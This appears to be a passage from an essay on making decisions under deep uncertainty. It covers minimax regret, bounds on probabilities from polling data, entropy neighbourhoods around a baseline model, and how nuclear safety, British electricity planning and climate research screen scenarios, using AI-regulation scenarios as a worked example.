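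Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the method to a poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted answered, and 54.4 per cent of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about those who did not answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters usually assume that, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, people who do not answer resemble those who do. This assumption reduces the range to a single figure, 54.4 per cent, but Dominitz and Manski do not find it credible.

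Between these extremes, Dominitz and Manski suggest limiting how far support for Trump can differ between respondents and non-respondents. If the difference is at most 4 percentage points, the range is about 50.5 to 58.3 per cent, and Trump has a majority. If it can be 5 points, the range becomes 49.5 to 59.3 per cent, and he may not have one. Researchers could look for a sensible limit in past elections, and Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014. How useful that study is for a new election depends on how stable polling conditions have been since.

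Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusions that rest on them less believable. An extra assumption can narrow a range of probabilities, as in his example of three clinicians whose patient records give survival probabilities of 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If the three groups have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. This is sounder than intersecting the advisers' ranges for C, because each clinician's range follows from data, whereas an adviser's range is only an opinion. But the groups may have different chances of survival, in which case the narrower range is not justified.

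Such assumptions can reverse a minimax-regret choice. When everyone must receive the same treatment, Manski compares the largest regret of each treatment, which is the other treatment's upper bound minus its own lower bound. If survival is between 50 and 60 per cent with treatment 1 and between 30 and 90 per cent with treatment 2, the largest regrets are 40 points for treatment 1 and 30 points for treatment 2, so the minimax-regret choice is treatment 2. If an assumption lowers treatment 2's upper bound from 90 to 70 per cent, the largest regret of treatment 1 falls to 20 points, and the choice changes to treatment 1.

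### When a narrower set leads to a worse choice

Narrowing the credal set can hurt a decision maker who uses minimax regret, even when the true distribution stays in the set. Cheng (2022) gives an example in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*. A risky option pays 1 in the first of two states, which has probability q, and nothing in the second. A safe option pays 2/3 in both.

If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the largest expected regret is 2/3 for the risky option and 1/3 for the safe one, so the safe option is the minimax-regret choice. Suppose data narrow the range to between 3/5 and 1. The risky option's largest expected regret falls to 2/5 × 2/3, or 4/15, while the safe option's is still 1/3, so the risky option becomes the minimax-regret choice. But the risky option's expected payoff is q, which is less than the safe option's 2/3 if q is really between 3/5 and 2/3.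 In that case, the decision-maker would have done better without the data. Cheng uses the scenario measure here, and the distribution measure gives the same reversal.

The worked example can go wrong in the same way. On the distribution measure, a limit of 30 per cent on the probability of C selects staged rules. Suppose new evidence correctly lowers the limit to 12 per cent, and the true probability is 10 per cent. The government then switches to light rules, whose expected result is 1.3 units worse than that of staged rules.

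Cheng proves that this cannot happen if the rule is to maximize the lowest expected payoff and the choice is between one uncertain option and one with a fixed payoff. In the two-state example, that rule keeps the safe option because the risky option's expected payoff could be as low as 3/5. The guarantee does not extend to all choices among several uncertain options, so the government could not rely on it.

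The example is only a weak reason to abandon minimax regret. After the narrowing, the risky option's expected payoff can fall short of the safe option's by at most 1/15, while the safe option's can fall short of the risky option's by as much as 1/3. Taking the smaller risk is sensible even though it sometimes turns out badly. But an analyst cannot defend a tighter cutoff merely by showing that the truth lies inside it, because the looser cutoff might still have led to the better choice.

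Data can also lead to the true hypothesis being excluded from the set. Cheng imagines that Netflix is deciding whether to recommend a standard film, which each user likes with probability 1/2, or a personalized one. Either every user likes the personalized film with probability 1/3, or each user has their own probability of liking it, which is at least 0.6. If the first hypothesis is true, about a third of users will like the film, but the second can fit the data better by assigning a probability of 1 to each user who liked it and 0.6 to each user who did not. A cutoff that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis would therefore discard the true one, however many users Netflix observed, and Netflix would recommend the worse film.

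Cheng proposes keeping every hypothesis whose average probability across the users is close to the observed frequency. This rule retains 1/3 and, with enough data, excludes the flexible hypothesis, whose average is at least 0.6. The film example is invented, but it shows that "let the data decide" is incomplete advice until someone chooses a test, and that a common test can fail badly.

### What data can and cannot settle

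The widest polling range, from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent, is a good counterexample to the claim that every limit on probability depends on someone's subjective probabilities. It depends on random sampling, truthful answers and arithmetic. A planner who used it in a minimax-regret analysis would have a credal set that didn't require anyone to judge how likely the non-respondents were to support Trump.

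A range that wide seldom helps with a decision, and narrowing it requires assumptions that the data do not supply. Manski accepts that judging an assumption credible is subjective, and his law includes no method for doing it. He says that the list of possible states is "subjective, but it is not an arbitrary construction". Dominitz and Manski likewise say that research can give the list "at least a partially objective basis", but they warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the list. They add that if the list is too short, the analyst may discard a good option as inferior in every case, and if it is too long, the analyst may keep options that credible information would have eliminated.

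Bradley makes a related point about dice. If two people roll the same dice, only the one who takes it for granted that the dice are fair knows the probability of every roll. Bradley thinks scientists decide what to take for granted using good sense, which no rule of rationality supplies. So the critics are right that a researcher uses judgment in accepting a limit of 5 points on the difference between two groups of voters. But readers can see the limit, test it against past elections and recalculate the result with a different one. They would find it much harder to check an analyst's bare statement that C is 5 per cent likely.

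A sharp limit on a probability can look as artificial as a sharp probability. An analyst who does not know whether the probability of C is 5 or 10 per cent may find it just as hard to say whether it is at most 15 or at most 20. In the worked example, this matters only when the limit is near a switch point, since limits of 15 and 20 per cent both select staged rules on either measure.

There is no sample for scenario C itself, because no society has gone through fast and harmful AI progress, or through comparable episodes in which harm could have occurred and did not. In the polling formula this corresponds to a response rate of zero, so the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The credal set then contains every distribution, and heavy rules win as they did in the original table. Narrowing the range requires an argument, an analogy or a forecast, from people or AI systems.

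Data about part of a scenario can still limit the probability of the whole. C cannot be more probable than fast progress, so good evidence that fast progress had at most a 30 per cent chance would put the same limit on C, even if nobody had any idea how likely harm was. Staged rules would then win on both measures. But this works only when the limit is low enough. If fast progress were nearly certain, the limit on C would be close to 100 per cent again.

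The lack of data is a worse problem for far-fetched scenarios. Nobody has observed a case like scenario D, in which heavy rules awaken a dormant machine, so the assumption-free range for D also runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Parliaments have passed many strict laws without waking any machines, but this is evidence about D only if we assume that those laws resemble the new one. Without some such assumption, the data provide no basis for treating D differently from C, and a minimax-regret analysis would have to give both their full effect.

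## Entropy neighbourhoods around a baseline model

Some decision-makers have a probability model but do not fully trust it. A central bank, for example, may have a model of inflation that fits past data and still suspect that it is wrong in ways nobody has identified. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* describes a method for such cases, which they adapted from control engineering. They treat the model as a baseline and ask how each option would do if the truth were some other distribution close to it. These nearby distributions form a credal set, bounded by a distance from the baseline instead of a separate limit on each scenario.

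### From a baseline to a worst case

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the distance. If the baseline gives scenario s the probability q(s) and an alternative gives it p(s), the relative entropy of the alternative is

D(p, q) = the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × ln[p(s) / q(s)].

Relative entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals the average evidence one observation would give for p over q if p were true.

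The method has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline distribution.
2. Choose a radius, and admit every distribution whose relative entropy is no greater. Alternatively, admit every distribution but charge a penalty of ξ for each nat of distance.
3. For each option, find the distribution that gives the worst expected result, after allowing for any penalty.
4. Choose the option whose worst expected result is best.

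Hansen and Sargent's standard rule measures the result in step 3 by loss, so it picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The same neighbourhood works with regret if each option's loss in a scenario is replaced with its regret. When Barlevy reviewed the field in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), economists had not made this substitution in macroeconomics, though they had used minimax regret elsewhere.

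The worst distribution multiplies each scenario's baseline probability by exp(loss/ξ), or exp(regret/ξ) in the regret version, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Hansen and Sargent call this exponential tilting. Suppose the government's baseline gives C a probability of 2 per cent, and the penalty ξ is 27.5 units of regret per nat. Light rules have a regret of 55 in C and none in A or B, so the tilt multiplies the weight of C by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the worst distribution for light rules gives C a probability of 13 per cent. For staged rules, whose regret in C exceeds their regret in A and B by only 12, the worst distribution gives C 3 per cent. Each option therefore has its own worst distribution, which shifts probability towards the scenarios where that option does badly.

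The tilting formula still holds when the analyst sets a radius instead of a penalty. They then adjust ξ until the tilted distribution lies on the edge of the neighbourhood.

### The radius in the worked example

On the scenario measure of regret, the choice switches from light to staged rules when the largest admitted probability of C reaches 3/43, or about 7 per cent. Only the probability of C matters for this comparison, because each set of rules has the same regret in A as in B. The radius needed to reach 3/43 depends on the baseline.

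| Baseline probability of C | Radius at which staged rules replace light rules |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.039 nats |
| 0.5% | 0.121 nats |
| One in a million | 0.71 nats |
| One in a billion | 1.19 nats |
| Zero | None |

Analysts often do not need to agree precisely on the baseline. At a radius of 0.2 nats, any baseline probability for C between about 0.15 and 2 per cent selects staged rules, so analysts whose probabilities differ by a factor of ten can still make the same recommendation.

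The bottom row is different because relative entropy is infinite when an alternative gives positive probability to something the baseline rules out. If the baseline gives C zero, no finite radius can restore it, and light rules win however cautious the government is. Hansen and Sargent also discuss other measures of divergence, such as Hellinger distance, and apply the same convention to them. (Wasserstein distance, which they mention but do not use, measures how far probability has to move between outcomes and can stay finite in this case.)

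A baseline probability of one in a billion is much closer in its effects to 2 per cent than to zero. The radius needed to raise a scenario to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of the scenario's rarity, so a small radius can bring back rare scenarios, including silly ones. If the baseline gives scenario D, the sleeping machine, a probability of one in a billion, a radius of 0.15 nats is enough to raise it to 1 per cent. Whoever writes the baseline still has to screen out such scenarios.

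Regret and loss can also lead to different choices in the same neighbourhood. With a baseline of 49 per cent each for A and B and 2 per cent for C, the choice moves from light to staged rules at a radius of about 0.039 nats under both criteria. It then moves to heavy rules at about 0.48 nats under loss and at 1.27 under regret. The second move comes at a smaller radius under loss because loss includes the full −20 that staged rules yield in C, although even the best option yields −5 there. Using the distribution measure of regret raises the radius at which staged rules replace light ones to 0.159 nats.

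### Setting the radius by detection error

Few people could say whether 0.039 nats is a large or a small departure from a model. Barlevy accepts that the baseline and the radius are often somewhat arbitrary in economics, and contrasts them with a puzzle about a lost hiker who knows that a straight road passes exactly one mile away but has forgotten the direction. That knowledge determines the set of possibilities, so nobody has to choose how wide to make it. One search path guarantees reaching the road within about 6.4 miles, and no path has a shorter worst case. Minimax regret picks the same path, because the shortest possible walk is one mile wherever the road lies.

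To make the radius less arbitrary, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, ask how easily data could expose the worst model as false. They imagine a statistician who gives the baseline and the alternative equal prior probabilities, looks at a record of data and picks the model under which that record is more likely. Let L be the likelihood of the data under the alternative divided by their likelihood under the baseline. The statistician errs if the baseline is true and L is above 1, or if the alternative is true and L is below 1. The detection error probability is the average of the two error rates, which works out as

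½ × E[min(L, 1)],

where E is the expectation under the baseline. It is one half when the models are indistinguishable and falls towards zero as data accumulate.

In one of their cases, the data cover 200 quarters, or 50 years, and the alternative shifts the average of each quarter's random shock by 0.10 standard deviations. The statistician picks the wrong model 24 per cent of the time. With a shift of 0.02 the error rate is 44 per cent, and with a shift of 0.40 it is 0.2 per cent. The shift of 0.10 amounts to 0.005 nats a quarter, or 1 nat over the whole record. In more complicated models the exact error rate is hard to calculate, so Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on it. The bound is loose, at 38.9 per cent when the exact rate is 24 per cent.

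An analyst calibrates the method by choosing a penalty, finding the worst model it produces and calculating the detection error probability. If that model would be easy to detect from the data, the penalty is too low and the analyst raises it. Anderson and colleagues used this method to study why shares earn so much more than bonds. They concluded that investors' fear of errors too small to detect could explain a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it.

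Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, reverse the order. They set the radius before looking at any particular decision, and they rely on an imagined future test instead of past data, since the past data may already have gone into the baseline. The analyst chooses three numbers:

- the chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline (α)
- the chance of correctly detecting an alternative, known as the test's power (1 − β)
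- the number of years T over which the test would run.

For models driven by continuous random shocks, the largest shift that the test could miss is

k = [Φ⁻¹(1 − β) − Φ⁻¹(α)] / √T,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The usual values of 5 per cent for α and 80 per cent for power give k = 2.48/√T, which corresponds to a relative entropy of 3.08 nats over the T years. Over 25 years the largest admitted shift is about 0.50 standard deviations a year, and over 100 years it is about 0.25. Balter and Pelsser interpret T as the period during which the analyst expects no structural break.

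Their approach has the advantage that nobody can adjust the radius after seeing which option it favours. Under Anderson and colleagues' procedure, the worst model depends on the decision problem, so the penalty does too. But 5 and 80 per cent are conventions that statisticians adopted for other purposes, and T is a judgment about how stable the world will be. Both methods replace an obscure number with numbers that people can discuss, but someone still has to choose those numbers.

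### Are the worst models too improbable to matter?

The economist Lars Svensson objects that the worst model tends to sit at the edge of the set, where models may be least credible. In *Robust Control Made Simple* (2000), he gives the example of a central bank that knows only a range for how persistent inflation is and a range for how strongly economic activity affects it. The worst case combines the highest persistence with the smallest effect if the bank responds weakly to inflation, and the lowest persistence with the largest effect if it responds strongly. Both cases are at corners of the set, so the outcome depends on where the analyst drew the edges, and someone who assigned probabilities to the models might find those at the edge extremely unlikely.

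Svensson uses a box of parameter values instead of an entropy neighbourhood, but the same point applies. An analyst can always increase an option's expected regret by giving more weight to the scenarios where its regret is highest, until the distribution reaches the limit set by the radius. In the worked example, the worst distribution for light rules always gives C the highest probability that the radius allows.

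Barlevy replies that policymakers turn to this method because they cannot assign probabilities to the models, and without probabilities nobody can show that the worst model is unlikely. He adds that a policy designed for the worst case is seldom useful only there, since it usually does nearly as well in similar cases. His first argument seems too strong. A person may be unable to assign a probability to a model and still have good reason to think it far-fetched, as with scenario D.

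Anderson and colleagues offer a better defence, though they do not present it as an answer to Svensson. If calibration keeps the worst model close to the baseline, decades of data could not reliably show that the worst model is false. An econometrician might have adopted it as the baseline, so it would be odd to call it absurd. Calibration therefore rules out some bad models, but being hard to reject is only weak evidence that a model is plausible. A thousand models that contradict one another could all be hard to distinguish from the baseline, and most of them would have to be improbable.

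### Sims and the sure-thing principle

In 2001, the economist Christopher Sims criticized the decision rule itself. As Barlevy reports, Sims argued that policymakers should not use rules that violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one action to another whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before knowing if the event will happen.

A bet shows how a worst-case rule can break the principle. An urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball, and the bet pays 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. The alternative is a certain 40. A person who follows the rule and knows that the coin landed heads takes the 40, because in the worst case the urn has no red balls. They also take the 40 if they know that it landed tails, since the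 urn might have no black balls. But before the toss, the bet wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 50 and they take it.

This reversal disappears when the person uses regret instead of loss. After the toss, the largest regret is 40 for the bet and 60 for the certain sum, so the person takes the bet in all three situations. This one example does not show that the regret rule avoids such reversals in general.

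Sims recommended that policymakers assign subjective probabilities to the scenarios and minimize expected loss. He thought worst-case analysis could still help by drawing attention to beliefs they might find reasonable on reflection. Barlevy replies that the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, even after someone explains the principle to them, and Barlevy sees no objective ground for faulting them.

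Sims's criticism has less force against a decision-maker who uses an entropy penalty than against one who uses a fixed radius. The reason is a result by the economist Tomasz Strzalecki, which Hansen and Sargent cite. If a decision rule belongs to a certain broad family of cautious rules and also obeys the sure-thing principle, its penalty must be proportional to relative entropy.

But this answer concedes much to those who say the method relies on subjective probabilities. Hansen and Sargent show that using the entropy penalty is equivalent to maximizing expected utility under the baseline with a more risk-averse utility function. In regret terms, the government picks the option with the lowest baseline average of exp(regret/ξ). An official who sincerely believed that C had a 2 per cent chance, and who disliked large regrets enough, would make the same choice. In the worked example, the government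 and the official would both prefer light rules to staged ones when ξ is above about 27.6, and staged rules when it is somewhat lower.

Anderson and colleagues separate an official's dislike of large losses from a fear of undetected model errors by comparing choices across settings. The dislike of large losses should stay the same from one problem to the next, but an official who fears undetected errors should change the penalty when the data change. For example, when growth is persistent, a given penalty produces a worst-case model that is easier to tell apart from the baseline, so the calibrated penalty has to rise. Making this distinction requires data to calibrate the penalty.

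### Rival models and unknown errors

The government's advisers may disagree about which of several specific models is right, and they may also suspect that all of those models are wrong in some unknown way. A single neighbourhood does not distinguish between these two kinds of doubt. Hansen and Sargent's earlier work put rival models into the same neighbourhood as everything else near the baseline, but *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020) separates the two. The decision-maker considers a range of weights for the specific rivals, called structured models, and then surrounds these with unstructured models, which need only be statistically close to them. The later paper on risk and misspecification allows a separate penalty for each kind of doubt.

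The separation makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose one model gives C a probability of 1 per cent and another gives it 6 per cent. If the government uses only the 1 per cent model as its baseline, it needs a radius of about 0.078 nats before staged rules replace light ones. If it also includes the 6 per cent model and allows any weighting of the two, a radius of about 0.0008 nats is enough. Adding one structured model reduces the required radius by a factor of almost a hundred. Disputes about whose model to include may therefore matter more than disputes about the radius.

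When decisions unfold over time, a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. To prevent this, some theorists enlarge the set of models until it contains every combination of the step-by-step probabilities in the original models. Hansen and Sargent show that enlarging an entropy neighbourhood in this way admits so many models that the resulting decisions are implausibly cautious, which is partly why they prefer a penalty for unknown errors. They also want the decision-maker to check whether the worst-case distribution is believable, a test that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952.

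### An event that happens once

Calibration by detection error assumes a stream of data that could distinguish between the models. Anderson and colleagues describe agents who worry about alternatives that "available time series data cannot readily dispose of", and economic records can run to hundreds of quarters. Scenario C has no such record. Anderson and colleagues do not apply their formula to one-off events, so what follows is an inference from it.

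With no data, every model is equally compatible with the record, so L is 1 and the detection error probability is one half for every alternative. Calibration then excludes nothing that the baseline allows. If the baseline gives C any positive probability, distributions that make C certain remain, and minimax regret favours heavy rules. It favours light rules if the baseline gives C zero probability, because C is then excluded. The procedure reduces to ordinary minimax regret over the scenarios that whoever chose the baseline thought possible.

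Waiting to see whether C happens would not help the government much in deciding whether C's probability had been 2 or 7 per cent. If it relied on that single observation, it would be wrong about 48 per cent of the time. To reduce the error rate to 11 per cent, it would need about 100 independent episodes of the same kind.

Borrowing a radius from finance would not solve the problem either. Balter and Pelsser's radius of 3.08 nats measures how far a whole path of shocks can drift over many years before a test detects it. Applied to a single choice among A, B and C, it would let the probability of C rise from 2 to 88 per cent. Their test relies on future observations, so it does not require past data on new events, but it still assumes that those observations will accumulate for T years under a stable process. The start of fast and harmful AI progress could well be the structural break that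 ends that stable period.

Without a way to calibrate the penalty, it is also hard to argue that a robust decision-maker differs from the official who believes the baseline and dislikes large regrets. Both make the same choices, and there are no data to make the penalty vary in the way Anderson and colleagues describe. The critics therefore have a strong case against this kind of cutoff for one-off events. The cutoff starts from a full probability distribution, including a figure for C that somebody had to supply, and the technique economists use to constrain the radius can't be applied without data.

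Data about part of a scenario can help set the size of the neighbourhood, as they can help set limits on probability. If analysts had a long series of measurements of AI progress, they could use detection error to decide how far the true trend might differ from their baseline. That would calibrate the neighbourhood for the "fast" part of "fast and harmful", but the chance of harm given fast progress would still depend on judgment.

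## Expert screening in nuclear safety, electricity planning and climate research

When there are no data to limit a probability or calibrate a neighbourhood, organisations usually ask experts which scenarios to keep. A panel collects candidates from its members, earlier studies and outsiders, and removes any that contradict themselves or established science. Many of the rest will be similar, so the panel groups them and keeps one or two from each group. Finally, it decides which of these are credible enough to analyse.

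Grouping scenarios can determine the result of a minimax-regret analysis, because a panel is likely to pick the most typical member of each group, while the largest regrets tend to come from the least typical. In the British capacity case, both of the scenarios that determined the answer were variations on the core ones. A panel that kept only the five core scenarios would have removed both without judging either implausible.

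Reactor engineers, electricity planners and climate researchers have all argued more about the final judgment of credibility, and they have used different grounds for keeping or excluding a scenario.

### The maximum credible accident

In *WASH-1400*, a history published by the American nuclear regulator, Bartel (2016) describes how early reactor designers listed "credible" events that could damage the fuel and release radiation, then used the list to work out which safety features a plant needed. Engineers called these events maximum credible accidents, and later design-basis accidents. The list included the loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike, although everyone accepted that one was possible. The engineers relied on judgment, without calculating a probability for either event.

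Regulators had first tried to manage without such a list. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping the public away from every reactor by a distance that depended only on its power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

The formula required a zone extending five miles from a 250-megawatt reactor. The committee argued that too little was yet known about reactors to allow a smaller one. But at Hanford, the Washington State site where the government made plutonium for weapons, the formula produced zones that extended past the site's borders, and the government would not give up the plutonium. The committee therefore turned to engineering safeguards, and designing a safeguard requires deciding which accidents it must stop.

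Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that in 1950 the committee said its concerns would disappear if someone could show that a disaster had only a one-in-a-million probability. General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed in 1953 to calculate the probability by breaking a disaster into a chain of small failures. Eight months later, according to Bartel, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the ways a reactor might fail.

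Later attempts did little better. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor each year. When Brookhaven updated the study in the mid-1960s, a contractor concluded from the few operating records available that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which mixed judgment with failure data, gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. These last two results are at least a factor of 200,000 apart. The Commission's staff considered the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update. Given estimates this far apart, a qualitative screen was a reasonable choice.

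In 1966, experts realised that a molten core in the large new reactors might break through the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that engineers had until then counted on the containment to hold in every case, so they could say that widespread damage was impossible. Afterwards they had to say that it was possible but too improbable to make reactors unsafe. Once they lost confidence in the physical barrier, they could screen out the disaster only by judging its probability to be low. This supports the charge that cutoffs depend on probabilities, at least where analysts know how a disaster could happen and still want to exclude it.

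### Farmer's limit line

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, argued that there is no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones, since an "incredible" accident is often a combination of ordinary failures. He proposed that engineers analyse a whole range of accidents by probability and consequences. He drew a limit line on a graph of the size of a radioactive release against its frequency. Designers had to make any accident above the line rarer or smaller. A design was acceptable with respect to any accident below it, however easy that accident was to imagine.

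A line that weighted all expected harm equally would require a release ten times as large to be ten times as rare. Farmer made his line steeper for large releases because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that met Farmer's limit, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

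The line limits one accident at a time, so it doesn't distinguish a plant with one possible accident just below it from a far more dangerous plant with fifty. Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, warns against confusing such lines with probability distributions, which show how likely accidents of each size are. Lindell describes the lines as a way to reject certain foreseen risks, so they give no protection against an accident that nobody has thought of.

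A dispute over reactor safety in the United States soon tested whether anyone could supply the probabilities. Reactors are supposed to shut down automatically after a disturbance such as a loss of feedwater. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulators' advisory committee, warned that the shutdown system was far more likely to fail when needed than people had recognised, because a single fire or manufacturing defect could also disable its backups. General Electric put the odds of a disturbance without a shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Commission, called "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. All four reactor manufacturers argued that such an accident was not credible.

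The dispute led the Commission's staff to state a numerical safety goal for the first time. They wanted the probability of a major accident to be no more than one in a million, and that of any single type of accident to be no more than one in 10 million. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such figures without generations of operating experience. The goal also depended on how finely analysts divided accidents into types.

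The Commission also used a numerical probability to exclude the worst category of accidents, known as Class 9, from its environmental impact statements. It judged their probability to be one in 100 million, which it did not consider credible. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to justify this with more than judgment. The Commission had excluded a scenario because of a subjective probability, which critics suspect every panel of doing.

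### From a list of accidents to a calculation

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the list with a calculation. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finished it. Nearly 60 experts worked on it, using fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of individual parts combine to cause an accident. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a shared defect also disables both once in 1,000 demands, they fail together about eleven times as often. Errors in estimating shared defects can therefore matter much more than errors in estimating individual pump failures.

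Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in January 1979. The NRC now says the study was rescued by the major reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. According to Wellock, the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Its search for sequences of failures had been worth doing, even though its probabilities were unreliable.

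General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the regulators' list overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. Three Mile Island began with such a mishap, and it was made worse by a valve that stuck open, which nobody would have called incredible. A panel can therefore miss a disaster without rejecting it, if it looks for events that start large and doesn't trace the consequences of small ones.

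Regulators now use numerical cutoffs for many hazards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally lets designers exclude an internal fault from the design basis if they expect it to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. For hazards near a plant, such as an explosion on a passing train, the NRC's guidance uses a cutoff of about one in 10 million a year, or one in a million if the estimate is deliberately cautious.

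Even with these numbers, "credible" has no single meaning. In *Credible NCS Accident Sequences*, Hill (2019) reports a poll in which British specialists in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions ranked eight terms, including "unlikely", "incredible" and "impossible", from most to least probable. Their votes for "not credible" ranged from second place to eighth, and no place received more than six of the 23 votes. In the specialists' draft paper on terminology, the figures for "not credible" varied between sites and ranged from below one in 100,000 a year to one in 10 million a year.

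### Least Worst Regret in Britain

British electricity planners call minimax regret Least Worst Regret. The system operator has used it for capacity purchases and, in its yearly Network Options Assessment, to decide which grid reinforcements should go ahead. The futures come from a small set of Future Energy Scenarios. Anderson and Zachary describe these as different ways Britain might reach its target of net zero greenhouse-gas emissions by 2050, although the 2020 set also included one that missed it. Planners who write scenarios by working backwards from a goal are screening for relevance to policy. This helps show what a policy would require, but the resulting set can include unlikely futures and omit likely ones.

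The last of these possibilities is serious because no more than n + 1 scenarios decide a choice of n continuous quantities. With a single quantity, such as total capacity, the scenarios that matter are one that favours more capacity and one that favours less. With two quantities, the decision is a point on a plane, and scenarios pulling in three directions are enough to hold it in place. The result requires three conditions:

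- Any blend of two permitted decisions is also permitted.
- In each scenario, any blend of two decisions whose regret is below a given level also stays below that level.
- There is a single best decision for each set of scenarios.

In the capacity case, the planners' prices for capacity and unmet demand justify adding capacity in each scenario until one more megawatt would prevent only about 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand. Unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. A shortage therefore becomes expensive quickly, while the cost of surplus capacity rises more steadily, so the recommendation is closer to the severe scenario's requirement than to the mild one's. If unmet demand falls at the same rate in every scenario, adding 1 gigawatt to the severe scenario's requirement raises the recommendation by between half a gigawatt and 1 gigawatt.

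Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to the operator, which used it as the basis for a thorough study of its scenarios in 2017, and that year's recommendation stood. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. By 2022, when Anderson and Zachary published, the operator had not dropped the rule or, as far as they report, added weights to the scenarios. It had instead checked the most extreme scenarios more carefully, which is sensible, but those checks do not establish how extreme a scenario must be to be excluded.

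Grid projects are a harder case because planners either build a line or don't. The n + 1 limit no longer applies, and Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects in which all five scenarios matter.

| Scenarios included | Projects that minimax regret selects |
|---|---|
| All five | None |
| All except A | X and Y |
| All except B | X, Y and Z |
| All except C | X and Z |
| All except D | Y |
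| All except E | Z |

Planners who left out one scenario could therefore get any of five building programmes, depending on which scenario they omitted. The example is artificial, but it shows that a panel choosing grid projects cannot assume that only the extreme scenarios need care.

As a remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners name a few core scenarios, attach extreme versions to each, and state only that an extreme version is less likely than its core. Under slightly stricter conditions, at most n + 1 of these groups determine the answer, but several scenarios within each group can contribute. In the worked example, the government's analysts might treat C (fast and harmful progress) as an extreme version of B (fast and benign progress) and say that C is no more likely than B, which limits the probability of C to at most 50 per cent. On the scenario measure of regret, staged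 and heavy rules then tie, each with a largest expected regret of 9, and light rules come last with 27.5. Any stricter limit on C relative to B puts staged rules first. This method still requires planners to compare probabilities, as does any ranking of scenarios by likelihood.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. The panel declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide what to do about it, and that without probabilities from the experts, users would make up their own. Some would treat all the scenarios as equally likely, and their answers would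 then depend on which ones the panel had happened to include.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the authors, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated experiments, but nobody can rerun a century of social and economic history. In their view, any probabilities for the scenarios would be opinions, and presenting them as expert estimates would give a false impression of knowledge. They wanted researchers to study the full range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

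But the 2000 report's full range left out what the report called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios in the literature. Its authors could have defended this on grounds other than likelihood, for instance that disasters are hard to model. Anyone who used the 40 scenarios for a minimax-regret analysis would still have missed some of the futures most likely to decide the result. And calling these scenarios outlying came close to ranking futures by likelihood, which Grübler and Nakicenovic said could not be done with any authority.

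### The dispute over RCP8.5

Schneider's prediction that users would supply their own probabilities came true for the next set of scenarios. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, lists the four "representative concentration pathways" that climate researchers adopted: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5. The numbers give the approximate extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. The designers of RCP8.5 meant it to represent the high end of published scenarios without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists described it as "business as usual", as if it were the most likely outcome.

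Climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They asked researchers to label the scenario an unlikely worst case and wanted scenario developers to start giving probabilities.

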